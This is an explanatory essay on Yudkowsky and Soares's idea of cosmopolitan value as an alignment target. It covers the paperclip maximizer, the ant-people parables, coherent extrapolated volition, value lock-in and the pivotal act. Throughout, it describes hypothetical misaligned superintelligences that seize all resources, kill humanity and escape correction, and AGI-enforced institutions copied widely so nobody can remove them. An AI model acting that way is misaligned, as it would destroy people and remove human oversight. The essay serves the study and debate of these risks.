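# Cosmopolitan value as an alignment target in the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares

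## What cosmopolitan value means

Cosmopolitan value includes the lives and ways of living of nonhuman minds, however strange, as well as those of humans. Its opposite, parochial value, serves the tastes or interests of one group, such as the people alive today. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use the distinction to say what a superintelligent AI ought to aim at. Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, and Soares is its president. They are best known for predicting that a superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They have written less about the future they hope for, which has many kinds of minds, a great number of them not human.

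*Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) describes superintelligence as AI that far exceeds human performance. Alignment is the work of getting an AI to pursue the goals its builders intend, and those goals are the alignment target. Here, a misaligned AI is a superintelligent one whose goals are not what its builders would want on reflection.

Yudkowsky defined the term in Arbital's *Cosmopolitan value*, an entry in an online encyclopedia that he helped to found, and last edited it on 11 January 2017. Soares took up the subject in two essays of October 2022. *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient* has most of the philosophical argument; the other essay is about how an AI's builders can keep their own tastes from marking the future. He returned to it in *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (Soares, 2023). In 2025 the two men published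 a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and on its companion site they answered the question *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*

### "Value" as a placeholder

Arbital describes "value" as a metasyntactic variable, a programmer's term for a placeholder name. It stands for whatever the speaker ultimately wants from the future of intelligent life. That could be human flourishing, fun, or coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which is roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought faster.

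The practical reason for using a placeholder was to let people work on shared engineering problems before they had settled ethics. People disagree about ends and may go on disagreeing for a long time, but most of their proposals require someone to convey the end to the machine, keep that end stable while the machine rewrites itself, and leave a way to correct mistakes. The placeholder also separates the result people want from the instructions they give. An AI that only carries out carefully checked orders might contain no description of flourishing, and its builders would still have succeeded if flourishing resulted.

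Some views don't fit the placeholder. One is that every sufficiently intelligent mind ends up pursuing the same right end, in which case there is no alignment problem to solve. Another is that AIs will have desires of their own, that no AI will ever overpower everyone else, and that a good outcome is one where all parties, including machines, pursue what they want and trade. On this second view, trying to choose the AI's goals looks like a mistake or an injustice. People who think this way are the most likely to hear "alignment" as a polite word for domination.

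### Two accounts

In *Cosmopolitan value*, Yudkowsky starts from the literal meaning of "cosmopolitan", "of the city of the cosmos", and gives two accounts of what the attitude is.

On one theory of ethics, what is valuable to humans is what they would come to value if they knew more, thought longer, and changed themselves in ways they believed were right. Their present tastes cover only part of this. An alien civilisation might look so bizarre that a human visitor would find nothing there to like. But a visitor who really understood it and tried to care more widely would see a galaxy worth no less than our own.

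The other account relies on history and needs no theory of ethics. People have repeatedly met strangers, found their ways repugnant or confusing, and later discovered that the strangers had good things of their own. They came to call this change of view moral progress. A cosmopolitan learns from this pattern and accepts in advance that other beings may have valuable lives, even if the value is hard to see at first.

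These accounts can lead to different conclusions. The ethical one makes wide concern a forecast about where human reflection would end, and the forecast could be wrong. Soares acknowledges this. He defends cosmopolitan intuitions on the condition that they survive reflection, which he strongly suspects they will. The historical account gives a firmer rule, but all its examples are human. The peoples who were misjudged shared a brain design with those who misjudged them, and that is a good part of why their ways turned out to make sense from the inside. We have no comparable reason to expect the same of an arbitrary machine. So history gives us good reason to suspend judgment about strange minds, but much weaker reason to think that any mind, once understood, will prove to have a life worth valuing. Yudkowsky's answer to his critics depends on this difference.

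### The argument over the paperclip maximizer

Critics charge that people who worry about AI are prejudiced against it. In his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses one version of this charge, the economist Robin Hanson's accusation that writers on AI risk are "othering" the machines and seeking too much control over the values that steer the future. The companion to *If Anyone Builds It* quotes blunter statements. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has asked whether it would be so bad if AIs took over and killed everyone, and has called it arrogant to think that the human form should last forever. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly told Elon Musk that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete and the best would win. When Musk objected, Page called him a "specieist".

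Yudkowsky had answered the charge years earlier in *Value is Fragile*, published on 29 January 2009. In the version on Read the Sequences, an imagined critic calls him a bigot and is content to leave the galaxy to agents that are nothing like humans but find great value in their own goals. Yudkowsky replies that he has no problem with such a galaxy, even one full of pleasures he couldn't begin to empathise with.

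In the Arbital entry's longer reply, alignment theorists protest that their critics are failing an ideological Turing test, meaning that the critics couldn't state the theorists' view well enough to pass for one of them. The theorists, too, grew up on science fiction in which AIs offered friendship and humans mistreated them. (*The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which Yudkowsky wrote with Bostrom, has a section on how to tell whether an AI has moral status.) The theorists would be glad of an intergalactic civilisation of non-organic beings who enjoyed their daily lives in ways no human could understand. But a paperclip maximizer, an imagined AI that turns all the matter it can reach into something worthless, would not build one. The worthless thing is paperclips in the classic version and tiny molecular squiggles in the version Soares prefers. Yudkowsky predicts that a critic who saw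 that universe and fully understood it would be as horrified as he is. In his account, the two sides disagree about what the machine would do, not about how widely to care.

An AI could fill the universe with things that are complex but as worthless as paperclips. In a parable that Soares wrote in 2023, an engineer who values complexity takes comfort in thinking that an AI's goals will surely be complex. The AI then burns humanity for fuel, along with young alien civilisations around other stars, and fills galaxy after galaxy with puppet shows. No two shows are quite alike, so they are complex in the technical sense, but nobody watches them and the AI has no feelings with which to enjoy them. The parable is a counterexample for critics who might define a good future as merely an intricate or unfamiliar one.

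It is odd for a tolerant outlook to reject most of the goals a mind could have. In the companion to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain this as a cosmic version of the paradox of tolerance. Most possible minds are not cosmopolitan, and one that was hungry for resources would prevent any other civilisation from existing in its region of space. They can imagine a mature civilisation choosing, with guardrails, to create some minds that care nothing for variety or sentience, but they rule out giving such a mind absolute power.

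This argument answers critics who would in fact recoil from the paperclip universe, but it does not cover the whole dispute with the critics. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, complained in a comment on Soares's 2023 essay that the meaning of "cosmopolitan values" was unclear, and that the ambiguity hid most of the substance of the disagreement. He then summarized what someone like Hanson or Sutton believes. Part of it is a prediction that AIs will not produce anything so sterile, so the paperclip example tells us little about actual successors. This is the kind of dispute Yudkowsky described. Another part is a moral view about how much control one generation may take over the next. On this view, humans should not make enormous sacrifices, or keep AIs as permanent slaves, to make sure that human values win. They would not want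 such treatment if the positions were reversed, and they have gained from changes in values that their ancestors might have wished to stop. Someone could accept Yudkowsky's forecast about the paperclip maximizer and still hold this moral view about less extreme machines.

### How a human value can be cosmopolitan

In *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient*, the longer of the October 2022 arguments, Soares guesses that the future humans would choose on reflection is much better than the one a random alien species would choose. This seems hard to reconcile with cosmopolitanism.

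His answer is that cosmopolitanism is itself a human value. He would be glad if aliens held it too, but at least humans do. He compares a cosmopolitan human to a citizen who sincerely opposes nationalism. The citizen has a nationality, but that doesn't make the conviction about that nation. In the same way, a human can judge the universe by values found in human brains without caring only about humans.

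Soares says that cosmopolitanism is neither indifference nor an average of all possible goals. In his view, a cosmopolitan should be happier to hear that friendly and diverse aliens are turning a galaxy into a great civilisation than that a paperclip maximizer is turning it into paperclips. Someone who reacted the same way to both reports would have stopped valuing anything.

He also holds that cosmopolitan value is as fragile as ordinary human value. The short phrase covers many separate requirements for the future, and a species that evolved elsewhere has no particular reason to share all of them. An alien civilisation might respect something roughly like cosmopolitan value and still miss much of it.

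Soares also claims that no standard of value exists outside all minds. If our values are written anywhere, he says, they are written in our brains, or in something that follows from the state of our brains. On this view, calling present human values flawed means that they fall short of some standard the human brain already points to. He adds that humans would have no reason to follow a value system merely because it was inscribed in the heavens, just as they would have no reason to follow a set of goals merely because a pile of sand happened to spell them out in Morse code.

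A moral realist will reject this last claim. If moral truths hold whatever anyone thinks, a more intelligent species might know them better, and a human preference for human-derived values would be a bias in need of correction. Soares asserts the opposite more than he argues for it. Even if he is right, the same could be said of a xenophobe's judgments, since every judgment that moves a human to act comes from a human brain. The claim explains how a cosmopolitan is entitled to rank outcomes at all, but Soares needs the claim about fragility to justify ranking human choices above alien ones.

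### Ant-people, Fuzzies and the Blight

Soares tests the idea on three invented species. One of them, the ant-people, would like to kill humans and lay eggs in their corpses, but holds back because an enforced treaty protects humanity. He thinks humans should still trade with the ant-people, treat them fairly, and enjoy having them around. If humans would want to be kind even to creatures who don't care about them in return, Soares reasons, then that kindness is a human value rather than one every mind must share.

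The Fuzzies are small, defenceless, and not yet technologically mature. They live on a planet inside the ant-people's territory, and the ant-people are about to annihilate them. Soares thinks humans should bargain with the ant-people for the Fuzzies' rights, because war is wasteful, while still caring about the ant-people's welfare. But he thinks humans should not give up any of their compassion for the Fuzzies to meet the ant-people halfway, whereas an observer who gave every preference equal standing might look for a midpoint between the wish to exterminate and the wish to live.

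The Blight looks vaguely alive and clearly isn't sentient. Soares would keep some of it in museums and clean up the rest.

This is the hardest case to reconcile with the Arbital entry, which warns people not to trust their first impression of a strange way of life. A lack of sentience alone can't justify the verdict either. Elsewhere in the same essay, Soares finds it plausible that a universe in which humans trade with unfeeling crystal formations would be better than one without them, provided the crystals have a weird culture, an amazing history and interesting minds. He doubts that "feelings" or "experiences" mark the right boundary for moral concern, and says that humans should not rush to settle the question. So the Blight must be bad because it lacks all of these qualities. An observer would have to study it for a long time to know that, so the verdict is consistent with cosmopolitan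 value only if the study happens before anyone clears the Blight away.

### Who gets the stars

Then there is the matter of property. Suppose humanity can reach three times as many stars as its alien neighbours can. Giving them a third of the human share would make the two equal. Soares thinks humanity probably should not do it. Humans value fairness a great deal, he says, but not enough to outweigh the cosmopolitan value that would be lost in the vast majority of cases, because he expects most of the value in a mixed universe to come from the humans and from their dealings with the aliens. (He makes an exception for a gift that fulfils some bargain struck across counterfactual worlds.)

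It would be unfair to read this as the view that humans count for more because they are human. Soares would rather meet aliens than have the universe to himself, even though meeting them would leave fewer stars for humanity. He also wants the question investigated far more thoroughly before anyone settles it. A person with no loyalty to any species could agree that resources should go where they do the most good.

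But one of the parties supplies the standard for this comparison. The ant-people could make the same argument with a standard drawn from their own brains and conclude that they should keep their stars, or have some of ours. Soares's position is cosmopolitan about whose lives count, but not about who decides how to weigh them. On his view of ethics it could not be, since any set of weights has to come from some mind.

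Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* with Yudkowsky, has proposed an idea that is easy to confuse with cosmopolitan value but differs on this point. *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom 2024) argues that there is probably a "cosmic host", an entity or group of entities whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. Its members might be distant civilisations, superintelligences, gods, or the operators of a simulation we live in. Such a host may have norms, as clubs and nations do, and Bostrom thinks humans would have reason to make any superintelligence a "good cosmic citizen" that respects those norms.

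Some of his reasons are prudential, since how the host treats us may depend on what we do. Others are moral. The norms might partly constitute morality, or newcomers might owe deference, just as a passenger in a sleeping compartment should leave the window open if everyone else has asked for that, even if he is strong enough to shut it. Or, if moral truths are objective, the host may know them better than one species with an odd evolutionary history.

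Bostrom holds that a civilisation's own moral outlook does not determine how hard it may push for its goals. He lists possible ways to allocate votes in a cosmic order, including one per person, one per civilisation and one per joule of free energy, and warns humans against choosing the scheme they find fairest and insisting on it. Soares consults human values to decide how to divide the stars, but a good cosmic citizen could not settle the question that way. Such a citizen might also have to respect a norm that left the Fuzzies to the ant-people, though Bostrom allows citizens some legitimate influence over what the norms are. An obvious weakness is that nobody knows what the norms are or whether there are any, though Bostrom expects a superintelligence to be better at finding out.

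The two positions could be reconciled if humans, on reflection, came to value deference of this kind. Bostrom also observes that people would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred, although the expected number of galaxies is the same. That preference makes sense if each further galaxy is worth less to them than the one before. If humans would still value galaxies this way on reflection, the stars that Soares would keep are worth less to humanity than his argument assumes, and humanity would lose rather little by giving a third of them to the ant-people.

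## Aiming at it without locking in today's values

Even if the people who build a superintelligent AI hold cosmopolitan values and can give it any goal they like, they could still ruin the future by telling it to bring about their current best idea of a good one. That idea surely contains mistakes they can't see. EA Forum's *Value lock-in* defines lock-in as a state in which nobody can any longer change the values that determine the long-term future of life from Earth, so the term applies even if those values are the kindest of the 2020s.

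Soares discussed how to avoid locking in today's values in *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, posted as So8res on 8 October 2022. He had been telling people that somebody would probably have to carry out a "pivotal act", a drastic step that stops anyone from destroying the world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. Whoever took this step would most likely use an early AI to help. People sometimes asked in response whether so few should have so much control over everyone's future.

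### Ending the danger first

Soares grants much of the objection. In an ideal world, he says, a healthy and competent worldwide collaboration would manage the arrival of AGI. Since there isn't one, he thinks the job is left to whoever can prevent the catastrophe, and if they decline it because nobody should have such power, the world ends anyway. He doesn't think a committee would do well either, and he dismisses settling every aspect of the future at once by a binding vote of all humanity. But he holds that it is morally imperative that no small group directly decide how the future goes.

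Soares proposes that the group first make the world stable enough that nobody can wreck it with AGI, and make no lasting decisions while the danger and its time pressure continue. The group would then hand the question of what to do with the universe to some healthy process that leaves room for moral growth. He compares this process to the "long reflection" in the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, though he would prefer a short reflection if that is enough. It might take little calendar time if aligned AIs, or human minds running on computers, did much of the thinking.

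Soares asks readers who see no tragedy in lock-in to imagine that the Romans had fixed their morals for all time two thousand years ago. A commenter on the essay replied that this proves little, because we judge the Romans by our own values. If morals only drifted at random, every age would look back and see steady progress towards itself. The reply seems right up to a point. The example still gives us reason to expect that our descendants will be glad we didn't bind them, but it can't show that whatever they come to believe will be an improvement. To show that, Soares needs a process that tends to correct mistakes, which the passage of time alone may not do.

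Soares expects the handover to be manageable if humanity gets that far. Science has often solved problems that looked hard, and a civilisation out of danger could take as long as it needed. Most people would do worse by their own standards if they froze their present morals, so they have their own reason to leave room for change. Researchers have already made some progress on indirect methods, of which there are many. He also thinks any group able to align an AGI must have been unusually competent and sane, and that such people are more likely than most to give up the power. As far as he knows, all the serious alignment researchers want to avoid leaving their fingerprints on the future.

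The points about character are the weakest because they describe the researchers Soares knew in 2022, while the people in control of the first AGI might be executives, generals or heads of government. Nothing in the plan makes them hand over control. Soares also says in the same essay that by far the most likely outcome is that humanity fails at alignment and destroys itself.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

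Soares deliberately leaves out any detailed proposal for the process, because he finds that many people hear such a proposal as the programme of one more political faction, this one made up of odd technologists. But he expects anyone who thinks seriously about the problem to reinvent ideas that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had long ago. The best known of these is coherent extrapolated volition.

Yudkowsky gave an early formulation in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He imagined what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. An AI would act on those wishes where they converge. He warned that the text would soon be out of date, and later added that he had a new insight within two days, though the text was still not far off.

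Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives a later version with more exact conditions. The AI does what currently existing humans would want it to do if they knew everything the AI knew, could think as fast as it does and consider all the arguments, and knew themselves perfectly, with better self-control or more ability to change themselves. So the AI wouldn't simply obey requests. A man who asks for a glass of water without knowing it is poisoned does not, in this sense, want that glass.

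The AI also acts only to the extent that most existing humans, extrapolated in this way, would predictably want the same things. For example, nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips but still disagree about much else.

Yudkowsky proposes CEV only for builders who are extremely confident that they can align an AI with a complicated target. This fits the order of Soares's plan, in which the early AI would have a much narrower job, such as keeping AGI from spreading, and nobody would have to define human wishes while competitors were catching up.

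CEV needn't be permanent. In a message to the SL4 mailing list, Yudkowsky explained that the collective volition of extrapolated humankind might choose to change its own workings, or to write some program other than a friendly AI. This addresses part of the worry about lock-in, but it doesn't help much if the extrapolation goes wrong at the start, because the people who would have to notice the error are themselves products of the extrapolation.

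*time to think about asi constitutions*, an essay on the EA Forum, raises the related complaint that CEV does not guarantee that we would now endorse the values it produces. A defender can reply that such a guarantee would be a form of lock-in. That is fair, but without the guarantee it is difficult to tell growth from malfunction. One reader of Soares's essay imagined humanity debating carefully for a thousand years and concluding that eating babies was a great idea. Most of us would think the debate had gone wrong. The same reader suggested treating a surprising conclusion from philosophers as some evidence that it is true and some evidence that the philosophers have gone mad. That is sensible advice for a person, but it is hard to see how to write it into CEV without letting present opinion overrule the result.

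### Whose wishes count

CEV starts from all living humans and weights them equally, partly for a practical reason. People who disagree about nearly everything might still accept a rule that counts everyone. A rule that counted only an arbitrary group, such as people whose names start with a vowel, would provoke conflict even if it led to much the same result.

Soares thinks the choice of starting group may hardly matter. He guesses that running CEV on him alone would give the same result as running it on all of humanity. His own extrapolated wishes would include fairness and humanity's right to choose its own future, so following them might lead the AI to consult everyone else. He thinks any difference would probably be minor. He also says that it shouldn't matter who the builders are if they do their job properly.

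Here Soares is guessing the result of a process meant to discover things he doesn't yet know. He is guessing from the values he has now, which happen to be generous. Somebody who cared mainly about the triumph of one religion or nation would guess differently, and Soares would have to argue that this person would give up those loyalties if better informed. He may be right about most people. Still, the uncertainty is a good reason to count everyone, because a wrong guess would then do much less harm.

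CEV starts from human wishes alone, so animals, digital minds and aliens count only if the extrapolated humans care about them. Soares can reply that they would care, because cosmopolitan value is a human value. The extrapolated humans could also vote to include others, and Wikipedia's *Coherent extrapolated volition* mentions building in a mechanism to widen the set of beings whose wishes are extrapolated. But CEV acts only where the extrapolated wishes agree, so these protections could fail. If half of humanity, on full reflection, wanted to end the suffering of wild animals and the other half did not, there might be no coherent wish for the AI to act on, and it would then do nothing for the animals.

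Including everyone from the start also has problems. It isn't clear what a chicken would want if it knew everything a superintelligence knows, or whether it would still be a chicken. Digital minds might be easy to copy, so giving each mind an equal share would reward whoever made the most copies. And Soares would have trouble giving the ant-people a share, because he doesn't want humans to compromise their compassion for the Fuzzies. A human starting point is parochial about who gets a say. It may also be parochial about who benefits, depending on what humans would turn out to want, which is unknown because nobody has run the extrapolation.

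### The objection that no process is neutral

In the comments on *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, one reader criticized Soares's statement that the goal should be for the future to be "great on its own terms". The commenter argued that a future can't care how it goes, and that people judge futures by human standards.

The commenter's main objection was that Soares seemed to promise a neutral way of letting values develop, when there isn't one. Someone has to decide what "knowing more" means, which experiences an extrapolated person goes through, and how to combine the values of people who still disagree. Even the same group of humans therefore has many possible CEVs. Several might be about equally good, like a favourite beef stew and a thirty-course modernist meal. Others would be bad, for example if the extrapolation exposed people to extreme stimuli designed to change them.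 To choose among these, the builders would have to use their own preferences about how preferences should change. The commenter wasn't much troubled by this, and thought we could accept that a good process will reflect our own preferences.

The commenter used an analogy from the blogger Scott Alexander to show why extrapolation can go several ways. Some train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area share a track between Balboa Park and West Oakland and then separate. Moral theories likewise agree about most ordinary cases, so we've never had to find out which one we were following. But once it becomes easy to create people, some utilitarians will want to create enormous numbers of happy ones and others will want to create none.

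Rob Bensinger, who had helped Soares edit the essay, defended it. He argued that human brains are very similar and that people have already converged a good deal on morality while living in conditions far from those in which they evolved. Where values conflict, people can bargain and compromise. He expects convergence on questions such as whether slavery is wrong, and much less on questions such as whether chocolate ice cream is better than vanilla, which society can leave to individuals. The universe has plenty of room for people to live in different ways.

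He also separates two meanings of "neutral". He agrees that no process is neutral in the sense of being free of all values. But "neutral" can also mean free of choices that are arbitrary from a human point of view, and he considers it an open empirical question how many such choices CEV needs. He guesses few or none where the stakes are high. On his reading, Soares was only asking the people who control an AGI not to favour their own current values over other humans' values, or over the values humans would develop with better moral understanding.

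Bensinger is persuasive about disagreements that rest on facts. He thinks a Catholic and a hedonistic utilitarian (who thinks only pleasure and pain matter) might end up agreeing, because he believes Catholicism is false and that a fully informed Catholic would abandon it. A Catholic would predict the opposite, but CEV doesn't require the builders to know in advance who is right.

He is less persuasive about what to do with the rest of the universe. Letting people live as they like settles how each of them spends a life, but not whether anyone should fill the empty galaxies with new minds, and cosmopolitan value is largely about questions like that. Even leaving people free is a moral position. In a comment on Soares's essay, quinn pointed out that preserving the future's freedom also preserves the possibility of torture. The same commenter would most dread being offered a button that ended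 all suffering and locked in quinn's own opinions about what a flourishing life is.

Another commenter in the thread thought Bensinger's critic assumed too much about ethics. Some moral realists hold that, like "healthy", "good" is relative to a kind of creature but can be studied by more or less ordinary scientific methods. If they are right, a process for finding human values could be as neutral as any other science. This is a serious reply, but it would help the builders only if they knew which methods to trust, and the philosophers who hold such views still disagree about what moral words refer to.

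Taken literally, "great on its own terms" would permit lock-in, since people in a world that had kept Roman morals for two thousand years would presumably think well of it. Soares's preference for our world over that one has to rest on whether people could learn, argue and change their minds as they formed their values. That is a commitment of his own, and a future built on it would reflect his views about how values should be formed. This is still far less intrusive than choosing the values themselves, because those who come later could reject the builders' opinions about nearly everything, including how the process should work.

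### How firmly values could set

The Romans could not have locked in their morals, because they died and their empire fell. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of the philosopher William MacAskill's 2025 paper *Persistent Path-Dependence*, explains how later technology could remove these limits.

The clearest mechanism for locking in values is an institution that an AGI enforces. Its founders write a constitution and align an AGI so that it understands the text and aims to enforce it. They give the AGI enough power to do so, and store copies of it in many places so that nobody can easily destroy them all. As later AGIs learn and change, the founders' successors can reload the original to check that the newer ones still have the same goals. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton whenever a dispute arose about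 the American constitution, and treating their answer as final.

Other changes would also make it easier to lock in values. Digital people need not age, so a generation with fixed opinions might never make way for another. Parents and companies could choose the preferences of the minds they create. People could also alter themselves, and a zealot might choose to become incapable of doubt. If star systems turn out to be much easier to defend than to attack, whoever claims them first could hold them indefinitely.

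One reader asked Forethought whether rival immortals and institutions would compete and so keep values evolving. They might, but if defence is strong enough, they could also coexist for ever, each with fixed values. MacAskill isn't confident that any of this will happen. He thinks there is a more than one in three chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up the development of better AI, will start within ten years, and that many of these mechanisms could then arrive in quick succession.

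This makes the middle of Soares's plan look more dangerous. A group that can stop everyone else from building AGI for as long as the reflection takes already has much of what MacAskill's founders would need. It could use that power to protect an open-ended debate or to end it. Soares relies on the group wanting to give up its power, but people could modify themselves to make sure they never do.

### From the pivotal act to backing off

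Some readers objected to the pivotal act from the beginning. Haydn Belfield, commenting on Soares's essay in October 2022, called planning on one risky and dangerous, and said more research was needed before anyone ruled out international cooperation. He preferred that states reach an agreement before anyone deployed a system capable of such an act. Bensinger answered that computing power keeps getting cheaper, so a consumer with a personal computer could eventually train an AGI able to destroy the world. He thought most hopes for governance depend on having something like fifty years of experience with human-level AI, when humanity might have five years or one.

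Belfield replied that arms control had sometimes moved faster than that. Britain proposed a ban on biological weapons in August 1968, and states signed the convention in 1972. New START, a nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, took about two years. These cases show that governments can agree quickly once they want to. They are weaker evidence about AI, since Bensinger worried that the technology would keep spreading after any agreement.

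Soares endorsed modest efforts at coordination in a footnote, but he thought a single global project was unattainable, so he spent the essay on what a small group should do. By 2025 his advice had changed. In the companion to *If Anyone Builds It*, he and Yudkowsky tell humanity to back off from building superintelligence for the foreseeable future. They still want it to exist someday, once people understand much more, and they call a civilisation locked for ever into twenty-first-century values "outright dystopian".

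Yudkowsky and Soares have the same goal as in 2022, but their practical advice no longer depends on a well-meaning group building advanced AI first. They say that humanity is now radically ill-equipped to choose the seeds of the long-term future, and that includes the people who would have carried out a pivotal act. Backing off from advanced AI would postpone most of MacAskill's mechanisms, which depend on it. It would also require the kind of worldwide restraint that Soares had thought too unlikely to plan around, lasting until someone learns how to build advanced AI safely.

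## Why Yudkowsky and Soares expect it not to arise by default

If a superintelligence would come to care about other minds without anyone's help, there would be little need for CEV or for a long wait. Yudkowsky and Soares think it won't. They don't lay their reasoning out in steps, but it has roughly these premises:

1. Cosmopolitan value makes many separate demands on the future, and a future that fails some of them can lose most of its worth.
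2. Training an AI doesn't select for those demands.
3. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more matter and energy, so an AI with some other goal would still want all it could get.
4. The first superintelligence would be strong enough to take it.

An AI without cosmopolitan concern would then stop other civilisations, human or alien, from existing anywhere within its reach.

### Many demands, and a training process that ignores them

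The first premise is that value is fragile. Soares claims in *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient* that a future can meet most of the demands and still go badly wrong by failing one. In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky gives the example of a mind that shares every human value except boredom, the dislike of repetition. Such a mind might find the single best experience and replay it until the end of time.

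But if Soares is right that CEV would give much the same result for him alone as for all of humanity, the demands can't be so exact that every difference between two brains matters. What humans have in common must then be enough to meet them, and whether an AI meets them depends on how much of that it picks up in training.

Soares thinks AIs would pick up very little cosmopolitan value by default. Evolution favours whatever persists and multiplies. Human values reflect parts of that pressure, so evolved aliens might share some of them. He expects AIs to come from a pressure more like "be good at these games", with games chosen by the builders in the hope that winning takes intelligence. The resulting goals would overlap less with ours than the aliens' goals would.

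This describes AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, better than today's language models, which start by learning to predict an enormous amount of human writing. Much of that writing is about people caring for each other, for animals and for imaginary aliens. This weakens the second premise, but how much depends on whether a model that can predict such writing also acquires the writers' values.

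### Vanilla ice cream and the Ant Queen

*Cosmopolitan values don't come free* mostly states Soares's position. He says he won't spend much time arguing for it, and mainly wants people to stop assuming he thinks only carbon-based life matters.

He prefers vanilla ice cream to chocolate, but he doesn't care whether an AI shares that taste. He would like it to share the human desire for everyone to have ice cream they enjoy and for alien minds to get their alien satisfactions. He thinks his critics hear him asking for an AI that likes vanilla. He hears them predicting that AIs will acquire the inclusive desire automatically, although it is quite narrow and specific in the space of possible goals.

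One commenter replied that wanting good things for everyone is only a few steps more abstract than a taste in ice cream, and another asked why selfish desires should count for less. Soares's main claim could hold even if both are right. If this desire is just one more human preference, there is even less reason to expect a machine to have it.

In the first of the essay's two parables, humans travelling among the stars meet the Ant Queen's Horde and say how happy they are to have brethren in the universe. The drones answer that they would like few things more than to murder the humans and lay eggs in their corpses, but the humans are too powerful, so they offer to trade instead. The humans ask whether the drones are sentient. A drone replies that the queen happens to be, and seems puzzled by the question. These humans grew up on *Ender's Game*, a novel in which the alien enemy is horrified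 to learn that it has been killing sentient creatures, so they can't see why a sentient queen would want them dead. The drones explain that she wants their resources. When the humans protest that sentient life surely respects other sentient life by nature, the drones reply that this is "a you thing".

The humans' goodwill is real, but it doesn't create any in the queen. The drones, however, simply deny what some of Soares's readers believe. One reader hoped that any AI able to reflect on the matter would come to want good experiences for all sentient beings, because nothing else seems worth wanting for its own sake. Someone with that view will say that a queen like Soares's is impossible. Human history gives the drones some support, since clever people have often understood exactly what they were doing to their victims and carried on.

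The other parable, about the puppet shows, begins with an engineer who doubts that an AI would be monomaniacal. A colleague points out that humans would look monomaniacal to an AI that wanted only molecular squiggles, because they would keep turning galaxies into happy civilisations and never spare one for squiggles. This applies the third premise to humans, who would also want every galaxy. What matters is how the galaxies would be used.

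The AI in the story is a next-token predictor that learned from text, so Soares evidently did not expect human writing to solve the problem. The puppets look vaguely human and satisfy drives that the AI picked up in training. The AI itself has long since had itself taken apart, because staying around to enjoy the shows was not the most efficient way to get more of them. Soares describes an AI that absorbed a good deal from us but kept the wrong parts. The story shows that this could happen, but gives no reason to think it likely.

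### Soares's odds

Soares put numbers on his expectations in 2022, when Bensinger asked him to sort possible futures into seven bins. He calls them off-the-cuff and says he would probably find some of them mistaken if he thought longer.

A strong utopia realises at least 95% of the future's potential value. A weak utopia falls short of that, but is at least as good as filling the reachable universe with glorious civilisations of ordinary humans. "Pretty good" means at least as good as filling it with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022. Below that come futures that are no worse than an empty universe, which he calls "meh" and divides according to whether they contain much conscious experience. A weak dystopia is worse than nothing. He gives a strong dystopia, about as bad as physics allows, less than half a percent in every case. Converted from odds to rounded percentages, his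 guesses are:

| Who shapes the future | Strong utopia | Weak utopia | Pretty good | Meh, conscious | Meh, unconscious | Weak dystopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans with aligned superintelligence | ~100 | ~0 | ~0 | ~0 | ~0 | ~0 |
| Humans who never build superintelligence | 3 | 15 | 21 | 15 | 42 | 3 |
| The same humans, if they keep control | 14 | 68 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| A random alien species with aligned AI | 1 | 1 | 43 | 22 | 27 | 5 |
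| Misaligned AI | ~0 | ~0 | ~0 | 10 | 90 | ~0 |

The row for humans who never build superintelligence is a weighted average of three cases. Soares gives a 50% chance that evolved aliens would eventually overrun such a humanity, 30% that a misaligned AI built by aliens would, and 20% that humans would keep control. The 42% for an unconscious "meh" is the sum of half of the aliens' 27%, three tenths of the misaligned AI's 90% and a fifth of the 7% for humans in control, or about 14, 27 and 1 percentage points. Nearly all of the 18% chance of some kind of utopia comes from the cases where humans keep control. The row looks gloomy because Soares expects humans to be overrun, though he thinks they would probably do fine otherwise.

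Aliens with aligned AI would be about as powerful as a misaligned AI, so the gap between 43% and almost nothing has to come from how the minds originated. Soares is much less sure about the aliens than about the misaligned AI. Some shared values could even make an alien future worse, since aliens who care about some of the things we care about may also want to do terrible things with them.

The bottom row covers only misaligned AI, so it doesn't estimate how often cosmopolitan value arises by default. It leaves out any AI that turned out to want what humans would ideally want without anyone steering it there, because that AI wouldn't count as misaligned. It includes near misses, and Soares gives them almost no chance of producing even a pretty good future. The row therefore reflects how fragile he takes value to be, and someone who doubts that fragility has no reason to accept the number.

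### Would anyone be there?

The nine-to-one odds against a future with much experience in it reflect Soares's doubt that such AIs would be conscious. He suspects that human consciousness is an accident of our evolutionary history and depends on at least one clumsy mental shortcut that a mind trained purely to be smart would probably lack. He is about 90% confident that if someone made hundreds of unrelated superintelligent AIs at random, fewer than 1% would be conscious. The other 10% is for the chance that this whole picture is wrong.

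To show that something could steer the world without experiencing it, Soares imagines a time machine that carries out a random series of actions and resets the universe unless a chosen result occurs. If the chosen result is a universe full of paperclips, an observer will see paperclips, along with factories and defences for the factories, even though the machine hasn't planned anything. The example shows that power over outcomes doesn't require consciousness, but it is much weaker evidence about a neural network, which can't try every possible future and has to get its results by something more like thinking. Soares says he is leaving out most of his argument, so his readers can't check the part that matters.

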